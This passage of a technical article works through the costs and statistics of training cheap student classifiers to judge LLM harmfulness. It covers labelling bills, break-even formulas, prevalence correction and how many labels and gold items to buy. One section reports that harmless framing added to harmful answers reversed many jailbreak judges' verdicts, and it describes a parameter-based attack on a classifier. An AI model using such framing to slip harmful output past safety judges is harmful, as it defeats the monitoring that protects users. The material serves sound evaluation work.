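The table shows what this could cost at 1.2 cents per call. The last column shows the lowest possible cost, assuming that calls stop as soon as the label is certain and that each prompt draws either only toxic or only harmless answers.

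| Candidates that meet the rule | Candidates needed | Ten calls each | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | $480 | $264 |
| 25% | 8,000 | $960 | $456 |
| 10% | 20,000 | $2,400 | $1,032 |
| 3.66% | about 55,000 | about $6,600 | about $2,700 |

The last row uses a measurement from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* by Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), who sent 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. An LLM judge marked 3.66% of the 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs as harmful. About half of the prompts were ordinary requests, but even for prompts labelled malicious, at least 93% of the responses were safe. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, so rates for leading commercial models could be quite different.

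A classifier can also be trained on lopsided data without discarding harmless examples. Mishra and colleagues compared six methods for each of five classifiers and chose the best for each by its results on validation data, mainly recall. One method was undersampling, which discards harmless examples until harmful ones make up 20% of the data. It was not the best method for any of the five classifiers. Repeating the harmful examples was best for two, giving them extra weight was best for one, and ordinary training was best for another. These three methods keep every label the buyer has paid for.

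### When filtering pays for itself

Yang and colleagues also claim a fivefold saving over an existing test of GPT-4. They repeated an earlier study's attacks by sending 17,000 prompts to GPT-4, which cost about $300, and found 121 violations. DistillSeq would need 240 prompts to find as many, which would cost $4. Labels would add $48 and training 35 cents, for a total of $52.35.

The $48 covers only one of the ten calls per prompt. The full labelling bill would be $480, more than the $300 test that the labels were supposed to make cheaper. Labelling would cost more than the test whatever the price per call, because it would take 40,000 calls and the original test took 17,000.

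Even with one call per label, the student would not pay for itself here. Only 0.7% of the 17,000 prompts led to a violation, while DistillSeq's prompts got toxic answers from GPT-4 in 21.4% of cases without a filter. Finding 121 cases with those prompts would take about 565 calls, or about 240 with the filter. The original test cost about 1.8 cents per call, so the student would save around $6 on testing but cost $48 to train. Nearly all of the claimed saving comes from using more effective prompts.

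A team doing the labelling would also find far more harmful cases than the test needed, because half of the 4,000 training prompts drew toxic answers at least 70% of the time. If the team wanted 121 examples and could use these, it would have them long before it finished labelling.

In a large test, the student could still save more calls than its training labels required. Raising the success rate from 21.4% to 50.7% reduces the average number of calls per case from 4.7 to 2.0. At 2.7 fewer calls per case, the student makes up for the calls used to produce 4,000 labels after about 1,500 cases if each label took one call, or about 14,800 cases if each took ten. Both figures assume that no prompts had to be discarded to get a balanced set.

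Filtering saves more calls when harmful answers are rarer, as long as the student can still recognise the prompts that cause them. Mishra and colleagues tested this by hiding the responses from classifiers they had trained on both prompts and responses. In their test data, 3.56% of the prompt-response pairs were harmful. Four of the five classifiers had a precision of 46 to 49% from the prompt alone, so a tester who sent only the flagged prompts would need about two calls per harmful answer instead of 28. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, reached only 7%. The researchers note that classifiers trained on prompts alone might do better.

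Mishra and colleagues used 34,946 labelled pairs for training and validation, with one answer each. At a saving of about 26 calls per harmful answer found, a tester would have to find about 1,350 harmful answers to save as many calls as the labelling used. The four classifiers missed 33 to 41% of the harmful pairs, so finding 1,350 would take some 60,000 new pairs. Someone with only a few thousand prompts would do better to send them all.

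The same data show why a student for one chatbot may not work for another. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. Models from the same family were more alike. For example, 43 prompts drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and from no model in another family. A team testing several unrelated models would therefore need to buy labels for each, although it could reuse the prompts.

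### The bill at current prices

The study's labels would be much cheaper at OpenAI's current prices. The table uses the study's assumption of 200 input and 100 output tokens per call. The last column applies the 50% batch discount.

| Tested model | Price per call | 4,000 labels, one call | 4,000 labels, ten calls | Ten calls, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 prices | 1.2 cents | $48 | $480 | – |
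| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7 cents | $28 | $280 | $140 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.14 cents | $5.60 | $56 | $28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.007 cents | $0.28 | $2.80 | $1.40 |

A tester can't save money by choosing the cheapest model in this table, because the labels have to come from the model under test. Newer models may also reason before they answer, which would add to the bill. With 500 reasoning tokens per call, the ten-call bill for GPT-6 Sol would rise from $56 to $256.

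The answers also need a new judge because Perspective API is closing. Judging all 40,000 answers with GPT-6 Luna would cost $4.20, assuming 1,000 input tokens and a short verdict for each. Using GPT-6 Sol would cost $84, which is more than the cost of generating Sol's ordinary answers. A team can reduce the judging cost by judging each answer as it arrives and stopping once the label is certain.

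Lower prices reduce the cost of labelling and the cost of testing by the same factor, so the student needs just as many cases to break even. If GPT-6 Sol had the success rates measured for GPT-4, a student trained on ten-call labels would still need about 14,800 cases. Sending every prompt in a 17,000-prompt test would cost only $24, which is again less than the labelling bill of $56.

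## Methods for choosing a training set size

Even if a student costs almost nothing to run, it saves money only if it scores more items than the number of teacher calls used to label its training set. With 4,000 labels, it has to score more than 4,000 items if each label took one call, and more than 40,000 if each took ten.

Other costs raise this threshold. The student is cheaper when

M·(c − s) > c·k·n + T,

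where M is the number of items to score, c is the price of a teacher call, s is the cost of a student verdict, n is the number of labels and k is the number of calls per label. T covers everything else that only the student requires, mainly training runs and staff time. A short verdict from GPT-6 Sol costs 0.21 cents, so $2,000 of staff time would pay for about 950,000 of them. With GPT-6 Luna, the same money would pay for about 19 million.

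The student's mistakes can also cancel the saving. Suppose it gets two more items in every 100 wrong than the teacher does. At 0.21 cents per call, the saving is gone if each extra mistake costs more than about 10 cents, and a larger test volume doesn't help. A student may still be worth training for its speed, since small ones can classify an item in milliseconds.

### How accurate the student has to be

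The accuracy a team needs depends on the base rate and on how it uses the verdicts. The table shows what a student with 90% recall flags among 10,000 texts when 1% of them are harmful. The apparent harm rate is the share of all texts that the student flags. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the apparent rate is nearly six times the true rate.

| False-positive rate | Texts flagged | Harmful texts among them | Precision | Apparent harm rate |
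|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 189 | 90 | 48% | 1.89% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 1.00% |

If reviewers check every text flagged by the student model in the first row, they read 6.5 texts for each harmful one they find. They would need a student with a much lower false-positive rate.

If the team only wants to know how common harmful texts are, it can correct the apparent rate. Let π be the true rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of texts that the student flags is

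p = π·r + (1 − π)·f,

and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

π = (p − f) / (r − f).

For the first row of the table, the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the correct rate. It doesn't identify which flags are false, so it doesn't help reviewers.

The corrected harm rate is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f. If the team measures f on 500 harmless gold texts, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. That alone gives the corrected harm rate a standard error of 1.1 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Having people label 500 random texts, without using the student, would give a standard error of 0.44 points. When harm is this rare, the correction needs either a very low false-positive rate or a very large gold set.

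### Measured errors of jailbreak judges

Real judges can distort a harm rate even when harmful answers are common. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 model answers from HarmBench. Three people labelled each answer, and by majority vote 45.3% were harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general LLMs given a short written instruction. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

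| Judge | Precision | Recall | Apparent harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

The measured harm rate for the same answers would therefore range from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the instruction for the LLMs, so some of the missed harm may come from its wording. Larger and newer LLMs could also do better.

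Gao suggests multiplying the apparent rate by the judge's precision. This gives 44.1% for the trained classifier, close to the human figure, but only 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, because precision doesn't account for harm the judge misses, a limitation Gao acknowledges.

Precision also changes with the base rate. Suppose a new safeguard reduced the true harm rate from 45% to 5%, and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate (16%). It would then flag 20% of answers. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision would estimate the harm rate at 16.7%, more than three times the true rate, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

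Even recall and the false-positive rate can change when the texts change. Gao added harmless framing to answers that the judges had correctly flagged, without altering the harmful part. At least one kind of framing reversed 57 to 100% of each LLM's verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. An attack that used the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two annotators then checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, found all 80 still harmful. In two cases, a refusal at the start of the answer had misled one of the annotators too. A gold set should therefore include any disguises the team expects to meet, and its labellers should read each answer to the end.

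### Correcting a rate with a few gold labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids relying on error rates measured elsewhere. The team runs the student on all its texts and has people label a random sample of the same texts. Counting "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the estimate is

harm rate = student's average on all texts + average of (gold label − student's label) in the sample.

If the student made the same errors as the HarmBench classifier, its average would be 52.9%, and the sample would show that this is about 7.6 points too high. If the student had judged many thousands of answers, 200 gold labels would give the corrected rate a standard error of 2.2 points. Without the student's judgments, the team would need about 530 gold labels for the same precision.

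When harm is rare, the method can require more gold labels than ignoring the student. At a 1% base rate and a 5% false-positive rate, it needs almost five times as many, because the false alarms add more variation than the student's correct verdicts remove. A refined version gives the student's verdicts less weight, but in this example it needs only about 13% fewer gold labels than ignoring the student.

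Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately takes fewer labels than sampling all texts at random. To estimate a 1% harm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,900 random texts. They could get roughly the same precision by labelling about 1,100 flagged texts and 1,600 unflagged ones, then weighting each group by its share of all texts. However, the unflagged sample would contain only one or two harmful texts, so the standard error would be uncertain.

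These corrections reduce the need for a large training set when the goal is to measure a rate. A mediocre student with a good gold sample can give an unbiased estimate, and a better student mainly reduces the number of gold labels needed. When the goal is instead to find individual harmful texts, the student's accuracy matters much more.

### The cheapest size on a known learning curve

If a team knows the learning curve and its prices, it can calculate the best training set size. The part of the cost that depends on the number of labels n is

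cost(n) = c·k·n + M·v·a·n^(−b),

where c, k and M have the same meanings as before, v is the average cost of a mistake, and a and b come from the learning curve. The first term is the cost of the labels, and the second is the cost of the mistakes that more labels could remove. The offset e adds the same cost at every size, so it drops out.

One more label costs c·k and saves about M·v·a·b·n^(−b−1). Setting the two equal gives the best size:

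n* = (M·v·a·b / (c·k))^(1/(1+b)).

Khan and Misri, for example, fitted a learning curve with an exponent of 0.25, and their student had an error of 13.1% with 2,818 labels. If e is zero, a = 0.131 × 2,818^0.25 = 0.954. If the student will score 100,000 items, each mistake costs $0.01 and each teacher call costs $0.001, then n* is 238,500^0.8, or about 20,000 labels. If each label takes ten calls, n* is about 3,200.

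The table gives the costs at other sizes with one call per label.

| Labels | Cost of labels | Cost of removable mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $2.50 | $134.90 | $137.40 |
| 5,000 | $5.00 | $113.50 | $118.50 |
| 10,000 | $10.00 | $95.40 | $105.40 |
| 20,000 | $20.00 | $80.20 | $100.20 |
| 40,000 | $40.00 | $67.50 | $107.50 |
| 80,000 | $80.00 | $56.70 | $136.70 |

Buying half or twice the best number of labels raises the total cost by only 5 to 7%, so a rough estimate is good enough. At the best number, the labels cost b times as much as the removable mistakes. Here, the labels cost $20 and the removable mistakes cost $80.

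The calculation also shows that this team hardly needs a student, because the teacher could judge all 100,000 items for $100, almost exactly what the student costs in labels and mistakes. The comparison is fair because Khan and Misri's test labels came from an LLM, so the curve counts only the mistakes that the student adds to the LLM's own. For a million items, the best training set would have about 126,000 labels, and the student would cost about $630 in total, compared with $1,000 for the teacher. If each label took ten calls, the student would break even only at about a million items.

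The formula assumes that a label based on ten teacher calls is no better than a label based on one. If repeated calls improve the labels, they reduce a. For a fixed total number of calls, making k calls per label is worthwhile only if it divides a by at least k^b. With b = 0.25, three calls per label must reduce a by about 24%, and ten calls by about 44%.

### Why the calculated size is fragile

The result of 20,000 labels is an extrapolation from Khan and Misri's 2,818 training examples, and accuracy did not rise over the last quarter of those examples. If accuracy had really levelled off by that point, buying 20,000 labels would waste about $17 in this example, or about $170 at ten calls per label.

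The cost of a mistake is often harder to estimate than the curve. If the team sets v ten times too high, the formula gives 6.3 times too many labels. Misses and false alarms also have different costs, so a single v can be misleading. The average cost of mistakes per item is

π·(1 − r)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − π)·f·(cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a missed harmful item costs a team $1 and a false alarm costs 5 cents. If 1% of items are harmful and the classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, misses cost an average of 0.10 cents per item classified and false alarms cost 0.25 cents. A learning curve that shows only overall accuracy would be the wrong one for this team, especially if half the test data were harmful.

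Weiss and Tian (2007), in *Maximizing classifier utility when there are data acquisition and modeling costs*, compared a calculated optimum with a measured one. They trained decision trees on 12 datasets and added up the costs of training examples, computing time and mistakes. For the largest dataset, which concerns types of forest, they adjusted a simple formula until it roughly matched the whole learning curve:

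accuracy = 0.78 + 0.22·n/(n + 120,000).

Suppose the classifier will score 100,000 items and a mistake costs 50 times as much as a training example. The formula then gives a best size of about 243,000 examples, which is about 30% higher than the 185,000 at which the measured cost was lowest. The formula was off by this much even though it had been fitted to the entire curve, and a team with only a pilot would have less data to fit it to.

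### Pilot subsets and repeated runs

A pilot measures the early part of the learning curve by training the classifier on increasingly large subsets of a modest number of labelled examples. Each subset should contain all the smaller ones, so that the change in score reflects the added examples rather than a fresh draw. The team should then repeat the sequence with different draws and random seeds.

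Weiss and Tian found that learning curves from single runs rose and fell irregularly, while averages over 20 or 100 runs were much smoother. They also tried a statistical filter that compares each training set size with the next and discards the larger one if the difference in accuracy isn't significant at 90% confidence. On one dataset, this removed all but one of the apparent drops in accuracy.

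A team training neural students usually can't do 100 runs at each size, but even a few help a lot. At 564 examples, the scores in Khan and Misri's two runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If that spread is typical, a team needs about five runs per size for a two-point improvement from one size to another to be twice its standard error.

Fitting a curve to the pilot results helps to estimate the required training set size when it falls between the sizes tested. Vangala and colleagues used this method on news articles in 16 languages to estimate how many labels their classifier needed to reach 95% of its full-data score. In 11 languages, the estimate fell between the last tested size that missed the target and the first that reached it. The other five estimates fell outside that range, some only narrowly. This was an easy test because the fit included the score for the full dataset,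 whereas a real pilot involves predicting scores at untested sizes.

### Extrapolating to a target score

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested predictions of how much data an image model would need to reach a target score. They started with 10 or 20% of each dataset, fitted a formula to the scores of models trained on small subsets, and used it to calculate the amount required. They then simulated buying the data in rounds, taking the new score after each round from a learning curve they had measured in advance.

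Small errors in predicted accuracy caused large errors in the estimated amount of data needed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a model needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Four formulas, each fitted to 600,000 images, predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

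When error follows a power law, it falls slowly as the training set grows. If the exponent b is 0.25 and the error is 10%, reducing it to 9% takes about 1.5 times as much data. A forecast that is off by one percentage point can therefore change the estimated number of labelled examples needed by half.

The formula that forecasts accuracy best can also give the worst estimate of how much data to buy. With 10% of ImageNet, an arctangent curve had the smallest average error of the four formulas, at 3.2 points. But a team using it to reach 67% accuracy would have bought about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times as many as it needed.

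The power law, by contrast, usually underestimated the data required. When the researchers could buy data only once, its worst estimates on five of the six tasks were between 43 and 58% of the amount needed. When they could buy in up to five rounds and refit the curve after each, the worst results rose to between 85 and 100%, because each round extended the measured curve towards the target.

Mahmood and colleagues also tried aiming slightly above the real target. They raised the margin on one dataset until the method reached every target there, then used the same margin on the others. With five rounds of data collection, the three formulas that tended to underestimate then led to collecting between about 1 and 2.5 times the minimum. With one round, the margin could cause a huge overestimate. On one driving task, it raised a power-law estimate from 58% of the required data to about 25 times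 the required amount.

For teams that can buy data only once, the researchers suggest fitting several formulas and using the smallest and largest estimates as lower and upper limits. On the image classification tasks, the true requirement fell between them more than 80% of the time. But the range could be too wide to use. For 3D object detection with a pilot set of 10% of the data, it ran from about half the amount needed to 31 times that amount.

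### Allowing for uncertainty about the curve

Several members of the same team then developed a method that weighs the risk of buying too little against the cost of buying too much. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, call it Learn-Optimize-Collect, or LOC. The team using it sets a target score, a price per example, a number of buying rounds and a penalty P for missing the target. LOC then works as follows:

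1. Train the model on subsets of the existing data and record the scores.
2. Resample those scores many times and fit a curve to each resample. Each curve gives a different estimate of the data required.
3. Turn the estimates into a probability F(q) that q examples will be enough.
4. Choose the purchases that minimise the expected cost, buy the next batch, and repeat with the new score.

With one round left and q₀ examples already in hand, the expected cost is

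c·(q − q₀) + P·(1 − F(q)),

where c is now the price of one example. The best purchase is the one at which the price of another example equals the penalty times the probability that this example would be the one to reach the target. In practice, the team picks a percentile of the estimates. If nine in ten fitted curves reach the target by 12,000 examples, buying 12,000 leaves an estimated 10% risk of failure. If the penalty is too small to justify any purchase, the best choice is to buy nothing.

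Mahmood and colleagues compared LOC with a single fitted power law on six image datasets. The extra cost in the table is LOC's spending above the minimum, averaged over the cases in which it reached the target.

| Dataset | Power law fails, one round | LOC fails, one round | LOC extra cost, one round | Power law fails, five rounds | LOC fails, five rounds | LOC extra cost, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
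| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 60% | 19% | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 4% | 99% | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 49% | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K | 77% | 12% | 203% | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes | 95% | 52% | 16% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| VOC | 36% | 25% | 56% | 6% | 0% | 84% |

LOC failed less often than the power law in every comparison, and it did much better with more rounds. With five rounds, it missed at most 2% of targets on five of the datasets, and its extra cost was usually much lower than with one. The failure rates include near misses, and many of the power law's shortfalls were small. Mahmood and colleagues also set the penalty at a million to a hundred million times the price of an example, which favoured buying more examples than necessary.

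LOC can also divide a budget between two kinds of data, such as labelled and unlabelled images. A safety team could in principle use it to split spending between human and teacher labels. However, its results were less reliable with two kinds of data. In one test with a single round, its purchases cost about 43 times the minimum on average, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 1% of cases. They recommend rejecting any suggested purchase that is plainly unaffordable.

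None of these experiments used text or labels from an LLM. They also address the problem that each round of collecting images can take months, which distillation mostly avoids. At the speed of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' teacher, another 10,000 labels would take less than an hour, so a team can keep measuring the curve instead of predicting it.

### Buying in rounds and knowing when to stop

Progressive sampling trains a model on larger and larger samples until more data no longer helps. Provost, Jensen and Oates (1999) ask how quickly the samples should grow and how to detect that the model has stopped improving, and both questions still apply. When labels cost money, a team should often stop adding data while the model is still improving.

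After each purchase of training examples, Weiss and Tian added the cost of the examples to the expected cost of mistakes, and stopped buying the first time the total rose. They tried this with evenly spaced training set sizes and with sizes that doubled each time.

On the four largest datasets, even spacing gave a total cost within 10% of the lowest measured in 37 of 40 combinations of dataset and moderate or high error cost, and the worst result was 16% above the lowest. It did worse when the error cost was very low, because the best choice was to buy almost nothing and even one extra purchase added a lot by comparison. Doubling was less reliable and nearly tripled the cost in one case, although it did better where random dips in accuracy caused even spacing to stop too soon.

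Yang and colleagues chose 4,000 labels for DistillSeq, also by comparing total costs at evenly spaced sizes, but they measured all the sizes in advance.

For a distilled classifier, the same rule says to buy another Δn labels if

M·v·(expected fall in error) > c·k·Δn.

In the worked example with one call per label, a batch of 2,000 costs $2 and is worth buying if it lowers the error by more than 0.2 points. No ordinary gold set can detect a change that small. Even when two students judge the same 860 gold items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point if they disagree on 9.5% of items, as Khan and Misri's repeated runs did.

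Adding labels in larger steps makes the improvement easier to see. On the same curve, going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels costs $10, lowers the error by 1.5 points and saves $15. The next doubling costs $20 and saves $13, so the team should stop at 20,000. Doubling may overshoot the best size, but on this curve, using twice the best number of labels adds only 7% to the total cost.

The team can also measure progress on items labelled by the teacher. GPT-6 Sol could label 10,000 test items for $21, which would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. These items measure only agreement with the teacher, so the team still needs the gold set.

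A single bad run can make the total cost appear to rise, so it is safer to stop only after two purchases in a row have failed to lower it. If labels are expensive, the team can repeat the last training run a few times before buying more. The same rules work with active learning if the method for choosing examples stays the same throughout. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood and colleagues found similar patterns when they replaced random selection with active learning in one experiment.

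### How many gold items to buy

The gold set has to be large enough for the decision that depends on it. For a proportion p and a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number of items is approximately

1.96²·p·(1 − p) / d².

If accuracy is 90%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 860 items. Recall depends only on the harmful items and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so each needs its own sample size.

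| Measure and expected value | Margin | Gold items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 90% | ±2 points | about 860 of any kind |
| Recall, 90% | ±5 points | about 140 harmful |
| Recall, 90% | ±2 points | about 860 harmful |
| False-positive rate, 5% | ±1 point | about 1,800 harmless |
| False-positive rate, 1% | ±0.5 points | about 1,500 harmless |

At a 1% base rate, 860 random texts would contain only eight or nine harmful ones, which is enough to measure accuracy well but far too few to measure recall. Finding 140 harmful texts at random would take about 14,000 human labels. Having people label more of the texts that a teacher or an early student flags, plus a random sample of the rest, would cost less, with the results weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. Testing recall only on flagged texts would leave out harmful texts that the student misses.

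With three judgements per item at the rate paid for the TikTok comments, 860 items would cost about $132.

### A procedure

1. Write down the policy, the expected test volume, the base rate, the price of a teacher call and the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Use a low and a high value for anything uncertain.
2. Build a gold set of about 860 items for the final test, with extra harmful items if recall matters. Collect another few hundred for choosing prompts and thresholds, so that these choices don't bias the final score.
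3. Compare several teachers, prompts and published classifiers on the smaller gold set. Use one call per label unless a trial shows that repeated calls remove enough error to pay for themselves.
4. Calculate what it would cost to have the teacher judge everything. If this is less than a few thousand labels plus the cost of building a student, use the teacher.
5. Buy a pilot of about 2,000 teacher labels, and several thousand more for a test set that measures agreement. Train on nested subsets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, with three to five runs at each size. Give the small subsets as many training steps as the large ones, and include a simple word-count classifier for comparison.
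6. Estimate what the last doubling saved over the expected test volume. If it saved more than the next doubling will cost, buy the next one. The next gain will probably be smaller, so treat a close result as a reason to stop.
7. Stop after two doublings in a row fail to pay for themselves. If the low and high cost estimates lead to different decisions, spend time on improving those estimates before buying more labels.
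8. Look at the remaining mistakes on the smaller gold set. If the student agrees with the teacher but both are wrong, change the prompt or the teacher. If one kind of harm causes most of the mistakes, buy labels for that kind.
9. Fix the threshold and run the final test once. Report recall and the false-positive rate with their margins of error, and correct any harm rate calculated from the student's verdicts.
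10. Repeat the gold test when the policy, the kinds of text or the attackers' methods change, and buy new training labels if the score has fallen. A student that selects prompts also needs a new test whenever the tested model is updated. Between these events, have people label a random sample of recent unflagged texts. If they find no harm in 300, the share of harmful texts among the unflagged ones is probably below 1%, which is reassuring only if the base rate is well above that.
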